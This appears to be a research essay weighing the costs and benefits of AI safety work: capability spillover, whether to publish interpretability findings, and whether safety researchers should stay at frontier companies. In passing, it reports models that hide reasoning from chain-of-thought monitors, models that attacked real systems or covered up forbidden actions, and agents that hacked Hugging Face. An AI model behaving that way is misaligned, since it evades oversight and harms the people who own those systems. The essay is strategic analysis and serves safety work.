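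If developers work twice as fast, a discovery that would once have saved them two months now saves them one. The same spillover therefore brings advanced AI forward by fewer months, but each of those months may be worth more. The table shows how valuable a month would have to be for a project that exactly broke even at the old pace to break even now.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Months the spillover costs | Value of a month at which the project breaks even |
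|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 | 0.05 points |
| 1.3 times | 1.5 | 0.065 points |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.10 points |
| 3 times | 0.67 | 0.15 points |

If the pace of AI progress has doubled, a project that used to break even now does more good than harm when a month is worth the same as before, but more harm than good when a month is worth more than twice as much. Suppose dangerous AI was 36 months away at the old pace and is now 18 months away. If preparation could remove the same amount of risk in either case, each month is worth twice as much as before, and the project still breaks even. If AI can also help with safety research, some of that preparation might still fit into the shorter time, but losing one of those months would do more harm.

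METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but many safety problems are hard to specify. A funder could pay for a similar study of safety teams, comparing how long they took to find and fix faults in 2025 and 2026. If developers work twice as fast and safety teams only 1.2 times as fast, the gap is widening, and a project that mostly helps developers is a worse bet than it was.

### Publishing interpretability research

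In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the arguments for and against publishing mechanistic interpretability research. Publication brings in new researchers, lets outsiders find mistakes and gives every company's safety team the same tools. But it gives ideas to the far larger number of people trying to make models more powerful. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest. That same month, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who supported interpretability research, argued that researchers should keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities.

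Interpretability research has already spilled over into model design. Anthropic researchers had described *induction heads*, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it the same way. In late 2022, a Stanford team looking for an alternative to the standard model design used a task based on induction heads to find out what rival designs lacked, then built a new component, called H3, that could do the task. The team also used an older memory test, so it is hard to say how much time the Anthropic finding saved, and the example is poor evidence that the spillover is large.

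The field's aims have since changed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving specific problems, using experiments to measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December. The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

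One reason is that developers may be losing the easier option of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants better tools for inspecting a model's internal activity directly, and more investigations into why models have attacked real systems or covered up forbidden actions.

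This strengthens the case for publishing monitoring tools, since at least two companies have the problem. It is less clear whether this reduces spillover. A tool that detects deception does little to help someone design a more powerful model, but Anthropic's team also studies how training shapes a model's behaviour, and that knowledge would help anyone who trains models.

Researchers at Anthropic still publish some methods in full. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts a model is using partway through its work. The older method averaged measurements from many positions in a text, and some of those measurements were very noisy. The new one groups the measurements and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released the code and an interactive demonstration. The method could help a safety team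 see a step that a model leaves out of its written reasoning, but it could also help a developer find out why a model gets sums wrong.

The break-even model is most useful here if one applies it to individual papers. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred unpublished findings, and publishing any of them would lower the risk by 0.001 points. For 95 of them, publication would bring dangerous AI forward by 0.002 months, which costs 0.0001 points. The other five explain why some designs learn faster, and publishing any one of those would bring it forward by half a month, which costs 0.025 points. The laboratory can then expect:

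publish everything: 95 × 0.0009 − 5 × 0.024 = −0.0345
publish nothing: 0
publish only the 95: 95 × 0.0009 = +0.0855

The best policy is to review findings before publication, because nobody can take them back afterwards. This holds even if the reviewers make mistakes. If they catch only two of the five dangerous findings, publishing the rest still does slightly more good than harm. They can also withhold findings they are unsure about, because withholding one dangerous finding makes up for wrongly withholding 26 useful ones.

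These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as a few papers do most of the harm and reviewers can recognise some of them in advance. Anyone who publishes everything or nothing would then reach a different verdict by using this method. To test whether reviewers can recognise such papers, a funder could find reviewers who don't know how interpretability papers from 2021 and 2022 were later used, give them those papers with the names removed, and ask which ones helped people build more capable models. If the reviewers cannot pick out the work on induction heads, a review will do little good, and the laboratory will have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

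### Safety jobs at frontier companies

In 2026, people in AI safety discussed the *equilibrium argument*, which is that a person who takes a safety job at a leading AI company has roughly no effect or a slightly negative one. Some safety work is good for business, because a model that misbehaves can damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits or regulation. The company will therefore pay for such work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. A person who takes one of these jobs mostly does what somebody else would have done. If they also accept less pay than an equally good replacement would, the company saves money and will probably spend most of it on capabilities.

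The argument allows for exceptions. Some work reduces the risk of catastrophe without helping the company commercially, so it might not have paid for that work otherwise. Someone who cares about the danger may also refuse to accept a good test score as proof that a model is safe, where a replacement would have accepted it.

The harm from the savings is easy to estimate, and it is tiny. Suppose the research in the break-even example took a hundred person-years, so each year of work lowered the risk by 0.001 points. A researcher accepts $200,000 a year less than the replacement would, and the company spends all of it on capabilities. Christiano guessed that the extra investment he and Habryka were discussing, about $10 billion, might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Two weeks would add about 0.023 points of risk, and $200,000 is a fifty-thousandth of $10 billion, so the savings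 add about 0.0000005 points. To make up for that, the researcher has to be better than the replacement by:

0.0000005 / 0.001 = 0.0005

That is 0.05 percent. Even if $10 billion brings powerful AI forward by 16 weeks, the researcher only needs to be better by some amount under 0.5 percent. What the company might do with the savings is therefore not a good reason to turn down a safety job.

Spillover from the work itself matters far more. If a month's delay is worth 0.05 points, a year's work worth 0.001 points breaks even when it brings dangerous AI forward by about 15 hours. If a month is now worth 0.10 points, it breaks even at about 7 hours. If the work instead brings dangerous AI forward by 30 hours, perhaps because it fixes faults that were delaying a release, it does about 0.001 points of net harm at 0.05 points a month. A researcher who achieves 20 percent more than the replacement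 then does 20 percent more harm. Greater ability helps in such a job only if the researcher uses it differently, for instance by persuading the company to delay a release.

Another part of the equilibrium argument is that incidents alarm companies and governments into working harder on safety, the extra work prevents incidents, and the alarm fades. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the incident gave companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. A safety team that prevents small incidents might therefore delay the reaction that would have prevented a large one.

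Suppose an incident would do 1 unit of harm, and a strong government response would prevent 20. On these figures, letting the incident happen is better if it has more than a 5 percent chance of producing a response that would not otherwise come. That threshold is low, but people would be hurt for the sake of a political reaction that might never come or might be a bad one. A safety team can avoid much of this dilemma by preventing the harm and telling governments how close the model came to causing it. The argument for letting incidents happen also accepts that safeguards become essential once a model could take control without them.

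Bengio (2026) makes a broader case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of modern AI and spent years discounting warnings about it. He thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejects the claims that the United States must get ahead of China and that only one particular company can be trusted to lead. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He therefore has an interest in persuading people to leave, but LawZero also gives them somewhere to go.

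Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. This advantage is the basis for one of the strongest cases for staying, *Ten people on the inside* (2025) by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He imagines a company that is in a hurry and unwilling to give up much for safety, but has about ten employees who take the danger seriously. Those employees could still look for evidence that the models are misbehaving and add safeguards that demand little of the company, which outsiders could design but not install.

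How much more a person must achieve inside than their replacement would to justify staying depends on what they would do if they left. The table shows this amount for someone who would do safety work elsewhere, assuming that inside work is beneficial on balance.

| Value of the outside job compared with the inside one | If nobody else would take the outside job | If somebody else would do it 80 percent as well |
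|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 33% more | 5% more |
| Half | 100% more | 11% more |
| Equal | No margin is enough | 25% more |

For example, if the outside job is worth half as much as the inside job and would otherwise stay empty, staying is better only if the replacement inside would achieve less than half of what the person does. If somebody else could do the outside job 80 percent as well, leaving adds only a tenth of the value of the inside job, so staying is better if the replacement would achieve less than 90 percent of what the person does. Bengio says that groups like LawZero lack people, which suggests that the middle column applies. But someone with a rare skill and a sympathetic manager may be very hard to replace inside.

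The METR assessment took only about half a person-year of work (two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks) and gave outsiders an estimate they could not have produced from public data. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the data, and the company decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains the author's move from Anthropic to METR by arguing that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. If that is right, more outside pressure may do more good than another safety researcher at a company that competition keeps from slowing down.

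For an individual researcher, the method settles the argument about savings. The remaining disagreement depends on whether the researcher's work speeds up releases and how easily each employer could hire someone else. The researcher can investigate the first question by asking what happened the last time their team reported a serious fault, and the second by asking LawZero or METR how long its vacancies have been open.

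Bengio, however, is asking many people to leave. A company can replace one researcher with the next-best applicant, but if two hundred leave together, it will run out of good applicants and may have to delay a model. If the replacements are half as good, the company loses 0.1 points' worth of safety work in a year, so the departure has to delay dangerous AI by two months to make up for it, leaving aside whatever the two hundred achieve elsewhere. If a month is now worth 0.10 points, one month is enough.

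Nobody has seen a departure on that scale, so nobody knows whether it would cause a delay of two months or none, especially if rival companies carried on. Here the method doesn't change a verdict or identify a fact that anyone could check beforehand. Undecided staff could still sign a private pledge to leave only if a set number of colleagues also sign. That would show, before anyone quits, how many are willing to go.
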